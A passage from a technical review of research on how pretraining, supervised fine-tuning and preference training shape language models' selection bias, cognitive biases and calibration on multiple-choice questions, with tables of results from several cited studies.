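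They trace the bias to the training data, partly because both models were less biased on CommonsenseQA, whose correct answers are spread more evenly across the letters. The MMLU answer key can't be the whole explanation. A was the correct answer to only 22.2% of the training questions, the lowest share of any letter, so a model that learned this imbalance would lean slightly away from A, but the 7B model leaned toward it. CommonsenseQA was also easier for these models, at about 80% accuracy, and a preference for a letter has less influence on questions the model can answer correctly.

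### Training against selection bias

Xue and colleagues developed a remedy in stages. They first trained the models to write the option's text after its letter, to strengthen the link between the two. They then gave the letter extra weight in the loss, especially where the model was unsure of it. Their final method, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), adds a wrong response to each question by pairing a random letter with the text of an incorrect option. Training lowers this response's average log-probability per token until it falls below a set limit, where the loss on the response becomes zero.

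| Training method | Bias, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Bias, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 7.7 | 54.6% | 3.8 | 59.2% |
| Letter and text | 4.7 | 53.8% | 5.6 | 58.6% |
| Letter and text, extra weight on letter | 3.0 | 54.4% | 3.1 | 58.7% |
| PIF | 2.7 | 55.0% | 3.0 | 60.0% |
| PIF, straight from the base model | 7.9 | 52.8% | 3.6 | 58.7% |
| DPO | 5.0 | 54.5% | 4.9 | 58.4% |

PIF gives both models their lowest bias, but PIF training started from the checkpoint in the row above, where most of the bias was already gone. When Xue and colleagues applied PIF directly to the base models, the bias was about the same as after training on letters alone. The wrong responses therefore do little to reduce bias by themselves.

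Simply adding a copy of each training question with its options in random order reduced the 7B model's bias score to 2.7 points, the same as with PIF. Accuracy was 54.3%, slightly below PIF's 55.0%. In another experiment, training on every possible option order for a small fraction of the questions also greatly reduced the bias. Because these two experiments changed the training data directly, they are good evidence that the arrangement of options in SFT data affects selection bias.

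The evidence that weak symbol binding is the cause is much less direct. Bias and agreement usually moved in opposite directions when the training method changed, but both measures are calculated from the same answers to reordered questions, so a model whose answers change less with the order will tend to improve on both, whatever the reason.

The DPO row is a rare direct test of preference training on lettered questions. DPO used the same kind of wrong response, paired with the correct one, and produced less bias than letter-only SFT in the 7B model but more in the 13B model. Xue and colleagues think it did worse than PIF because DPO uses only the difference between the two responses, even though one is known to be right and the other wrong. The test covered only two models and one kind of artificial pair, so it doesn't show how DPO on ordinary chat replies affects selection bias.

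### Removing the bias from the weights

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, edited already trained models without training them further. They showed a model 32 questions with the options in different orders and recorded its internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while answering. For each question, they subtracted its average activations when it answered correctly from its average activations when it answered wrongly. The question's content is the same in both cases, so the difference should mainly reflect the order of the options. This difference was largest in the last layers.

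The model's final step multiplies the last activations by a matrix to produce the logits. Bias Node Pruning scores each row of this matrix by how strongly it interacts with the measured difference, and sets the highest-scoring rows to zero. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues removed 32 rows. They also tried adding an "I don't know" option to the prompt and ignoring it when picking the most probable letter. The table gives results on ARC-Challenge. Its bias measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct letters, divided by the average accuracy.

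| Change | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 bias | Mistral 7B accuracy | Mistral 7B bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0.562 | 67.4% | 0.156 |
| Pruning | 56.7% | 0.434 | 67.2% | 0.157 |
| "I don't know" option | 60.7% | 0.364 | 69.8% | 0.108 |
| Both | 65.3% | 0.262 | 69.5% | 0.108 |

Pruning helped Llama 3 but did almost nothing for Mistral, and the extra option helped both models more than pruning did. The improvement in Llama 3 shows that the removed weights contributed to its uneven choices. Choi and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints, so we can't tell from this result which stage of training introduced the bias.

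Llama 3's bias also depended heavily on how Choi and colleagues read its answers. When they used its written answers instead of its token probabilities, it scored 65.7% with a bias of 0.086, without any method to reduce bias. That matches the best accuracy in the table with much less bias. Written answers had no such advantage for Mistral, which scored only 55.2%.

### Rewarding the same answer in every order

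Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. In ordinary GRPO, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If the same question appears twice with its options in different orders, GRPO treats the two versions as separate prompts. A model that always answers A can do well on one version and badly on the other without being penalised for the inconsistency.

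The permutation-aware version groups five orderings of each question's answer options: the original, its three other rotations and the reverse. It compares each reply's reward with the average across all five orderings. A reply gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It gets another 1 if it picks the most common answer in the group, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie. The reward also includes small adjustments for length and layout.

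The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy, followed by its agreement across all 24 orders. TinyMMLU is a 100-question sample of MMLU.

| Training | TinyMMLU | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% / 68.9% | 73.0% / 82.5% | 27.3% / 40.0% |
| PIF | 56.9% / 69.1% | 73.3% / 83.0% | 29.1% / 49.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.3% / 77.9% | 89.0% / 92.1% | 29.5% / 55.6% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 67.9% / 81.9% | 89.3% / 92.9% | 32.1% / 57.2% |

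Most of the gain in agreement came from ordinary GRPO, which has no explicit reward for consistency. The permutation-aware version added another 0.8 to 4.0 points. Training a model to get more answers right also seems to reduce much of its sensitivity to order.

Reordering the options normally changes both the letter and the position of each option's text. Zheng and colleagues tested the two changes separately in the trained Llama model. In one test they rotated the letters and kept the texts in place, and in the other they moved the texts along with their letters. On TinyMMLU, agreement was 83.8% when only the letters changed and 80.5% when only the positions changed. The figures were 95.6% and 91.9% on ARC-Challenge, and 67.2% and 65.0% on GPQA.

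Position therefore mattered slightly more than the letter on all three tests. The difference was much larger on JudgeBench, where the model chooses the better of two replies, with 79.0% agreement when the letters changed and 45.5% when the positions changed. Zheng and colleagues reported this breakdown only for the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training mainly reduced the letter effect or the position effect.

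The consistency reward can also cancel out the accuracy reward when most replies in a group pick the same wrong option. A reply with that option gets −1 for accuracy and +1 for consistency, while a correct reply gets +1 for accuracy and −1 for consistency. Both total 0, so the rewards don't favor the correct answer over the popular wrong one. If the consistency reward counted double, as in one of the settings Zheng and colleagues tried, the popular wrong answer would get 1 and the correct one −1.

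### Why a falling bias score can mislead

Many bias scores start from how often a model picks each letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that one such score combines two different kinds of behaviour. They ask every question once for each rotation of its options, so that each text appears once beside each letter. If the model sticks with one text, its answers fall evenly on A, B, C and D. Only questions whose answer changes can make the totals uneven, which gives

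bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The bias score is the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of answers each letter receives. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different answer text when the options are reordered, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated on those questions alone. Two invented models show how different behaviour can produce the same bias score.

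| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 50% | 10% |
| Answers on flipped questions: A / each other letter | 40% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Positional skew | 8.7 points | 43.3 points |
| All answers: A / each other letter | 32.5% / 22.5% | 32.5% / 22.5% |
| Bias score | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |

Model X changes its answer on half of the questions and has a slight bias toward A. Model Y gives stable answers to 90% of them and always answers A on the rest. Making answers more stable would help Model X more than Model Y, while removing the bias toward A would help Model Y more.

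Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 models on 12 tests, using first-token readings, and compared two corrections to the models' outputs. PriDe, which corrects for general letter preferences, reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The other correction runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text, and picks the text with the highest product. It removed about a third of the flips. The table covers the tests with at least three options. The second column shows how much accuracy varies when the correct option moves from letter to letter, and the last column counts questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation.

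| Correction | Range of accuracy across letters | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Given order and its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |

The second correction made many answers stable by settling on a wrong option, and the share of questions answered consistently wrong grew by more than twice as much as accuracy did. For about nine in ten of the newly stable wrong answers, that option was already the model's most frequent choice. The range of accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since it is about equally good for both corrections. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate, the skew and accuracy together.

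These corrections change a model's outputs after training, but the scores reported by Zheng and colleagues suggest that training for consistency can have the same effect. On questions where the model's most common answer is correct, its agreement equals its accuracy, so any difference between the two averages comes from the other questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU, the most common answer was wrong on 27 of the 100 questions after ordinary GRPO and on 25 after the permutation-aware version. Dividing the difference between agreement and accuracy by these shares gives the wrong answer's average lead over the correct one, which was 39 percentage points after ordinary GRPO and 56 after the permutation-aware version. The permutation-aware version therefore made the model more consistent in its wrong answers on the questions it missed. The increase was smaller elsewhere, with almost none for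 Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA.

Larger models may have less selection bias to remove. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy, so more accurate models tended to change their answers less often. On TinyMMLU, permutation-aware training improved agreement over ordinary GRPO by 4.9 points for Qwen3 8B but only 0.4 for Qwen3 32B, the largest model in any of these experiments on reducing selection bias through training. However, Qwen3 32B was still less consistent on harder questions. After this training, it reached 91.8% agreement on TinyMMLU but only 75.1% on GPQA.

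## Experiments on where cognitive biases in choices come from

Unlike selection bias, a cognitive bias is a reaction to what the question says. Psychologists use the term for regular departures from logic or from consistent preferences, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. Such biases are common in language models. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models multiple-choice tests of eight biases and found answers that fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Two studies with three authors in common seem to disagree about the cause. The first, from 2024, attributed the biases to instruction tuning and RLHF, while the second, from 2025, traced them mainly to pretraining.

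### The decoy effect, the certainty effect and belief bias

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) adapted three classic experiments on people. Each has control and treatment questions, and only the treatment questions contain the feature that should trigger the bias.

The decoy effect is a change in preference between two options caused by adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them. One control question offers a phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment adds a third phone for $438, also rated 60. The third phone is worse than the second because it costs more for the same quality, but adding it makes people more likely to choose the second phone over the first. The team also used frying pans, cars and real estate, and scored the cases where the decoy should favor the cheaper product separately from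 those where it should favor the more expensive one.

The certainty effect is an extra preference for outcomes without risk. The control question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, and the treatment offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. A cautious person may reasonably take the certain $3,000, although its expected value is $200 lower. But the treatment simply multiplies both chances by four. If *u* is the value a person places on a sum of money, and winning nothing is worth zero, then

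*u*(3000) > 0.8 × *u*(4000) implies 0.25 × *u*(3000) > 0.2 × *u*(4000)

so the same person should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. Many people switch instead, and the switch is the bias.

Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" don't imply that some diamonds are transparent, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People often accept the argument anyway. The control version has the same form but uses invented words that nobody has beliefs about, such as "zint" and "thade".

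For each experiment, the researchers name a target option that the treatment should make more popular:

bias score = share of treatment answers that choose the target − share of control answers that choose the target

A model that chooses the target in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human bias, and a negative score means it is in the opposite direction. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and there are two scores. "Belief valid" compares valid arguments that have believable conclusions with valid arguments about invented words. "Belief invalid" compares invalid arguments that have unbelievable conclusions with invalid arguments about invented words. In both, common sense points to the correct answer, so the scores measure how much it helps. Neither score includes arguments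 like the one about diamonds, where common sense misleads.

A score of zero is ambiguous, because a perfect logician would get zero on both belief scores, and so would a model that guessed at random or called every argument valid.

### Scores before and after tuning

The team compared three base models with related tuned models: GPT-3 with the later OpenAI models davinci-002 and davinci-003, T5 with Flan-T5, and Mistral 7B with Mistral 7B Instruct. They treated davinci-002 as instruction-tuned and davinci-003 as also trained with RLHF.

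| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief valid | Belief invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
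| Mistral Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The certainty and belief scores rose after tuning in every model family, though the rise in T5's certainty score from 0.09 to 0.17 was not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed, and some reflect fixed answer preferences. GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product in nearly all control questions, which left no room for a decoy to increase that choice, and it sometimes chose the decoy itself.

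The certainty score of davinci-003 is almost three times that of davinci-002, and *Instructed to Bias* presents this as evidence that RLHF amplifies biases. But OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either model, so other differences between them could be responsible.

Among the GPT-3 models, those with higher belief scores also judged more arguments correctly, so some of the increase may come from models starting to respond to the content of an argument at all. But greater accuracy doesn't always bring more bias. GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments correctly and had lower belief scores than either davinci model, at 0.07 and 0.49. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

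Belief bias persists in some newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured it in 14 models as how much more accurate they were on arguments where common sense agrees with logic than on arguments where the two conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 points. It was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 31.6 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

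### Different readings before and after tuning

The main weakness of *Instructed to Bias* is that it measures the answers of tuned and base models differently. For tuned models, the team used the written reply, such as "Option 1". Base models tended to ask further questions instead of answering, so the team compared the probability of each candidate answer, corrected by dividing it by the answer's probability after the single word "Answer:". The comparisons of first-token choices with written answers showed that changing how answers are measured can create or hide an apparent effect of training.

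Both readings also record only which answer wins. Suppose a treatment raises a base model's corrected preference for the target from 20% to 45% in every question. The other option still wins each time, so the bias score is zero. If tuning moved the same model's preferences closer to 50%, a shift of the same size could change its answers and produce a large score.

The team ran small-scale tests on the tuned models and got similar results with and without the correction. This suggests that the correction matters little for those models, but the tests don't show how it affects base models. The team also added examples of unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to teach the format without hinting at the answer. Most base models' scores stayed low, but the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral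 Instruct had scored without examples. At least in that case, the base model could show the bias before any instruction tuning. The bias hadn't appeared in the original comparison, perhaps because the model didn't follow the format.

### Cross-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, began with a model that didn't fit the earlier pattern. After SFT, OLMo-7B's certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, which is a certainty effect in the opposite direction to the human one. Its belief-valid score fell from 0.04 to −0.32. T5's belief-valid score had risen after tuning, and its certainty score had risen very slightly. The belief-invalid score rose in both models, to 0.53 in OLMo and 0.39 in T5.

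OLMo and T5 differ in both their pretraining and their SFT data. The team separated these two causes by cross-tuning, which means training each base model on the other's data as well as its own. Flan-T5's data came from the Flan collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and OLMo's came from Tulu 2, which consists largely of conversations. The result is a two-by-two design:

| | Tulu 2 data | Flan data |
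|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | three models | three models |
| T5-11B | three models | three models |

The three models in each cell differ only in their random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added weights. Biases should be similar within a column if they come from the data, and within a row if they come from the base model.

Because full fine-tuning of 12 models would have been expensive, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They also cut the Flan data from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu 2. Models trained on their original data recovered at least 85% of the MMLU improvement from full fine-tuning.

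The tests covered 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The other two were the certainty effect and belief bias. The benchmark has 1,000 test cases per bias, set in management scenarios. In one case, the model must choose what share of some equipment to allocate to a new testing protocol. In the treatment version, it is first asked whether the share should be more than 74%, which may pull its answer upwards. The score is the difference between the answers with and without that first question, divided by the larger answer, so a rise from 50% to 70% would score 0.29.

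### What changed with the seed, the data and the base model

The next table gives the scores for four biases, averaged over three seeds, followed by the scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models. In the benchmark, the framing effect is a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently, and loss aversion is giving more weight to losses than to equal gains.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan | Original OLMo | Original Flan-T5 |
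|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The belief-valid score follows the base model closely. It was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs, regardless of the tuning data. Loss aversion instead follows the tuning data. Its score was positive in all six Tulu 2 runs and negative in five of the six Flan runs. This could be chance, since it is one exception among 32 biases, and the original OLMo model, also tuned on Tulu 2, shows no loss aversion.

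The certainty effect's score varies too much between seeds to support strong conclusions. In OLMo tuned on Tulu 2, it was −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 with the three seeds. Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, varied more in the same three models, with scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu 2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky treat any score within 0.088 of zero as neutral, so changing only the seed can easily make a bias appear or disappear. A comparison of one base model with one tuned model, as in the 2024 study, can't distinguish this noise from an effect of the data.

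Averaging over seeds only partly reproduced the original models' scores. The averages correlated with those scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, even though the base model and the source of the data were the same. For example, Flan-T5's belief-valid score was 0.50, five times the average for the new T5 models trained on Flan. LoRA or the smaller Flan sample may explain some of the difference between the new and original models.

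To compare whole patterns of bias, *Planted in Pretraining* describes each model by a bias vector, the list of its 32 scores. A second version of the vector has 6,000 scores, one for each of 200 scenarios in 30 biases. The team grouped the vectors by base model and then by data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. The silhouette score compares a model's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and 0 for overlapping ones.

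| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Found by an algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model fits best or ties for best in every column. With the scenario scores, the algorithm, which was given no labels, also reproduced the split between OLMo and T5 with only two models out of place. The groups still overlap heavily. In the 32-score version, two models with the same base were on average 11% closer than two with different bases, and two with the same data were 4% closer than two with different data. With the scenario scores, the effect of the data was small but statistically significant.

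The last column shows a check on six fully fine-tuned models from other developers, three based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B. This check suggests that the result doesn't depend on LoRA. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping can't be significant at the 5% level.

### How both findings can be true

The first study compares models before and after tuning, while the second compares only tuned models with one another. Cross-tuning shows that the choice between Tulu 2 and Flan matters less than the choice between OLMo and T5. It doesn't show that tuning itself matters little, although *Planted in Pretraining* concludes that tuning makes only minor adjustments. For example, if instruction tuning on any dataset raised T5's belief-valid score by 0.3 and lowered OLMo's by the same amount, tuning would have caused the whole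 bias, yet the models would still group perfectly by base model.

Both sets of results suggest that tuning can change the size of a bias, sometimes greatly, while the base model may largely determine which biases emerge and in which direction. The 2025 study attributes this to latent biases that pretraining creates and tuning brings out. It did not measure all 32 biases in the base models, and their scores on the three it reported were close to zero, so the latent biases are inferred from the similarity of the tuned models. The base models also differ in more than pretraining data. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion, and it processes the prompt in a separate part of the network from the one that generates the reply. The check with Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are more alike, reduces this concern.

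The cross-tuning experiments also used only SFT, so they don't show how RLHF or DPO would affect the same base models. The main models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier.

### Tests on newer models and preference training

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the later training stages, using Olmo 3's published 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. They gave the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and sampled 30 written answers to each request from each checkpoint. Sampling written answers avoids the mismatch between probabilities and text in the 2024 study, though the base model still needed its own question-and-answer prompt. They counted a request as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. They then placed the same request in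 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the most common answer usually stayed the same in these situations, and shallow if it didn't.

Deep biases affected 9.8% of requests in the base model, 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% after RLVR, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9%. The base model already gave the monarch butterfly as its answer in 93% of samples, and SFT raised this to 100%. When asked for a random number, the base model always answered 1, while the SFT model answered 42 in 73% of samples but rarely gave that answer in the everyday versions of the request. The SFT model's deepest biases matched the base model's most common answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest.

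This supports the view that pretraining and tuning play different roles. Unlike the earlier studies, this one used requests that list no options and have no irrational answer, so it tests favourite answers rather than errors of judgement. Vo and colleagues also derived the requests from Olmo 3's own SFT data, which gave SFT an unusually good chance to affect the answers.

Preference training can also add a tendency absent from earlier stages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's tendency to favour harmless options stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then jumped at DPO. The Think version of Olmo 3 32B went through the same stages without developing this tendency. Its preference pairs compared reasoning, while the Instruct model's compared chat replies, so the content of the pairs is a likelier cause than DPO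 as a method.

Models with the same base can also differ greatly in how they handle risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Leading reasoning models mostly chose the higher expected payoff and were barely affected by either change, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct fell into different groups despite their common base. The intermediate checkpoints showed no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR, so Ge and colleagues suspect that SFT caused the difference. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and part of the gap may come from the Think model's written reasoning. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining fixes a model's biases regardless of later training data. Tulu 2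 and Flan may have been too similar to produce such a difference, since neither was designed to train long reasoning.

In RLHF, the base model can also have an influence through the reward model, which is itself a fine-tuned language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with identical preference data and settings. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about relationships lower. The pretrained models' probabilities differed in the same way.

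With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a reward model based on Qwen still differed from both of the others. The preference data therefore weakened the inherited leaning but did not reliably remove it.

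## Calibration measured before and after each training stage

Base models usually assign well-calibrated probabilities to option letters, while their post-trained versions are usually overconfident. Researchers disagree about which training stage causes the overconfidence. The evidence so far suggests that both SFT and preference training contribute, by amounts that depend on the data and the length of training.

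### Early measurements

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options from MMLU and several other tests. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The researchers expected good calibration only when the prompt lists the options, because otherwise a model splits an answer's probability among its different wordings.

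In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF-trained version of these models. It was badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. If the other three letters share the remaining probability equally, this temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 76%. Because the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF had probably stretched the gaps between logits by a similar factor throughout, and the answers given with more confidence were mostly still the ones more likely to be correct. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

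OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also showed that post-training had harmed calibration. Developers rarely publish this comparison now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

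*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 70B with its chat version on short-answer questions and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but the chat version had also been through SFT, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both stages.

### Six recent pairs of models

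*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU. It tested each post-trained model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template. Both prompts ended with "Answer:", so a letter was the natural next token. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
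|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every pair, while accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points with the plain prompt and another 1.1 with the chat template. ECE rose by an average of 15.8 points, 13.1 of which appeared without the template. Most of the increase therefore comes from the changed weights, and the chat template adds the rest.

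It is unclear exactly what these ECE figures measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe using the probabilities of all four options, whereas most studies use only the top choice. With the template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of the questions correctly and had a reported ECE of 0.421. If it had always put all its probability on one letter, its ECE would be 0.42 for the top choices but only 0.21 over all four options. The reported figure therefore seems to cover only the top choices, and the model seems to be almost always certain.

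The larger model in each family has the lower ECE after post-training. Greater accuracy may explain much of this, since a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate.

### Repairing calibration with labelled questions

Xiao and colleagues studied three models trained with DPO and a fourth, Vicuna 7B, which they describe as an RLHF model. For Tulu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, they plotted ECE at the base, SFT and DPO stages. The DPO checkpoint had an ECE of 0.195. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse spreading from chat replies to option letters.

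Their remedy is more SFT. They trained each model to answer with the correct letter, using five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA (a set of medical exam questions). They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, but in its basic form the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the letter. The next table compares it with temperature scaling, first on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources and then on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

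| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on familiar questions for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, it did much better for Olmo and Mistral and slightly worse for Tulu and Vicuna. But temperature scaling had lower classwise ECE, which takes every letter's probability into account, for all four models on the familiar questions. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers, which temperature scaling can't. It raised Tulu's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1% on the familiar questions and from 78.1% to 80.0% on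 ARC-Challenge.

The repair did not clearly worsen the models' chat replies. GPT-4 compared replies from before and after the repair and chose the repaired model's replies 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

A temperature of 2.5 had worked well for Anthropic's model, but the best temperature still left Tulu with an ECE of 0.113. Tulu's overconfidence must be less uniform, so some answers need a larger correction than others. Fine-tuning could correct answers by different amounts, and Xiao and colleagues report that it greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones.

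This success doesn't confirm that preference collapse caused the overconfidence. Cross-entropy on labelled questions favours calibrated answers regardless of the cause, so the same fix should work just as well on a model that became overconfident during SFT.

### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

A stronger version of the fine-tuning raised Tulu's accuracy on the familiar questions to 83.4%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a threshold, which is the highest accuracy that a given architecture and training method can reach with no calibration error. If the threshold is 60%, a model that scores less is in what they call the calibratable regime, where it could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model that scores more is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain.

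They place ordinary preference-trained models in the calibratable regime because basic fine-tuning improved both calibration and accuracy. The stronger version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which they believe pushes it out of this regime. To limit the harm to calibration, they add a second term to the loss. At each pass, the method groups the questions by the model's confidence, calculates each group's accuracy, and pulls the probability of the top letter towards that accuracy. Without this term, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. When they trained the model with only this term, it drifted to random guessing, which gave it an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

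The threshold is hard to use because nobody has measured it for a real model. Xiao and colleagues infer which side a model is on from how it responds to fine-tuning. The threshold also limits only the calibration that training can achieve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that always predicting the overall accuracy pushes ECE towards zero. A program could replace the stronger model's confidence on every question with 83.4%, its accuracy on those questions. This would remove the calibration error there without changing any answers, but the confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

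The jump to 83.4% is also weak evidence of broader general knowledge. The same training raised Tulu's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than two points, to 79.9%.

### SFT, preference training or the choice of models

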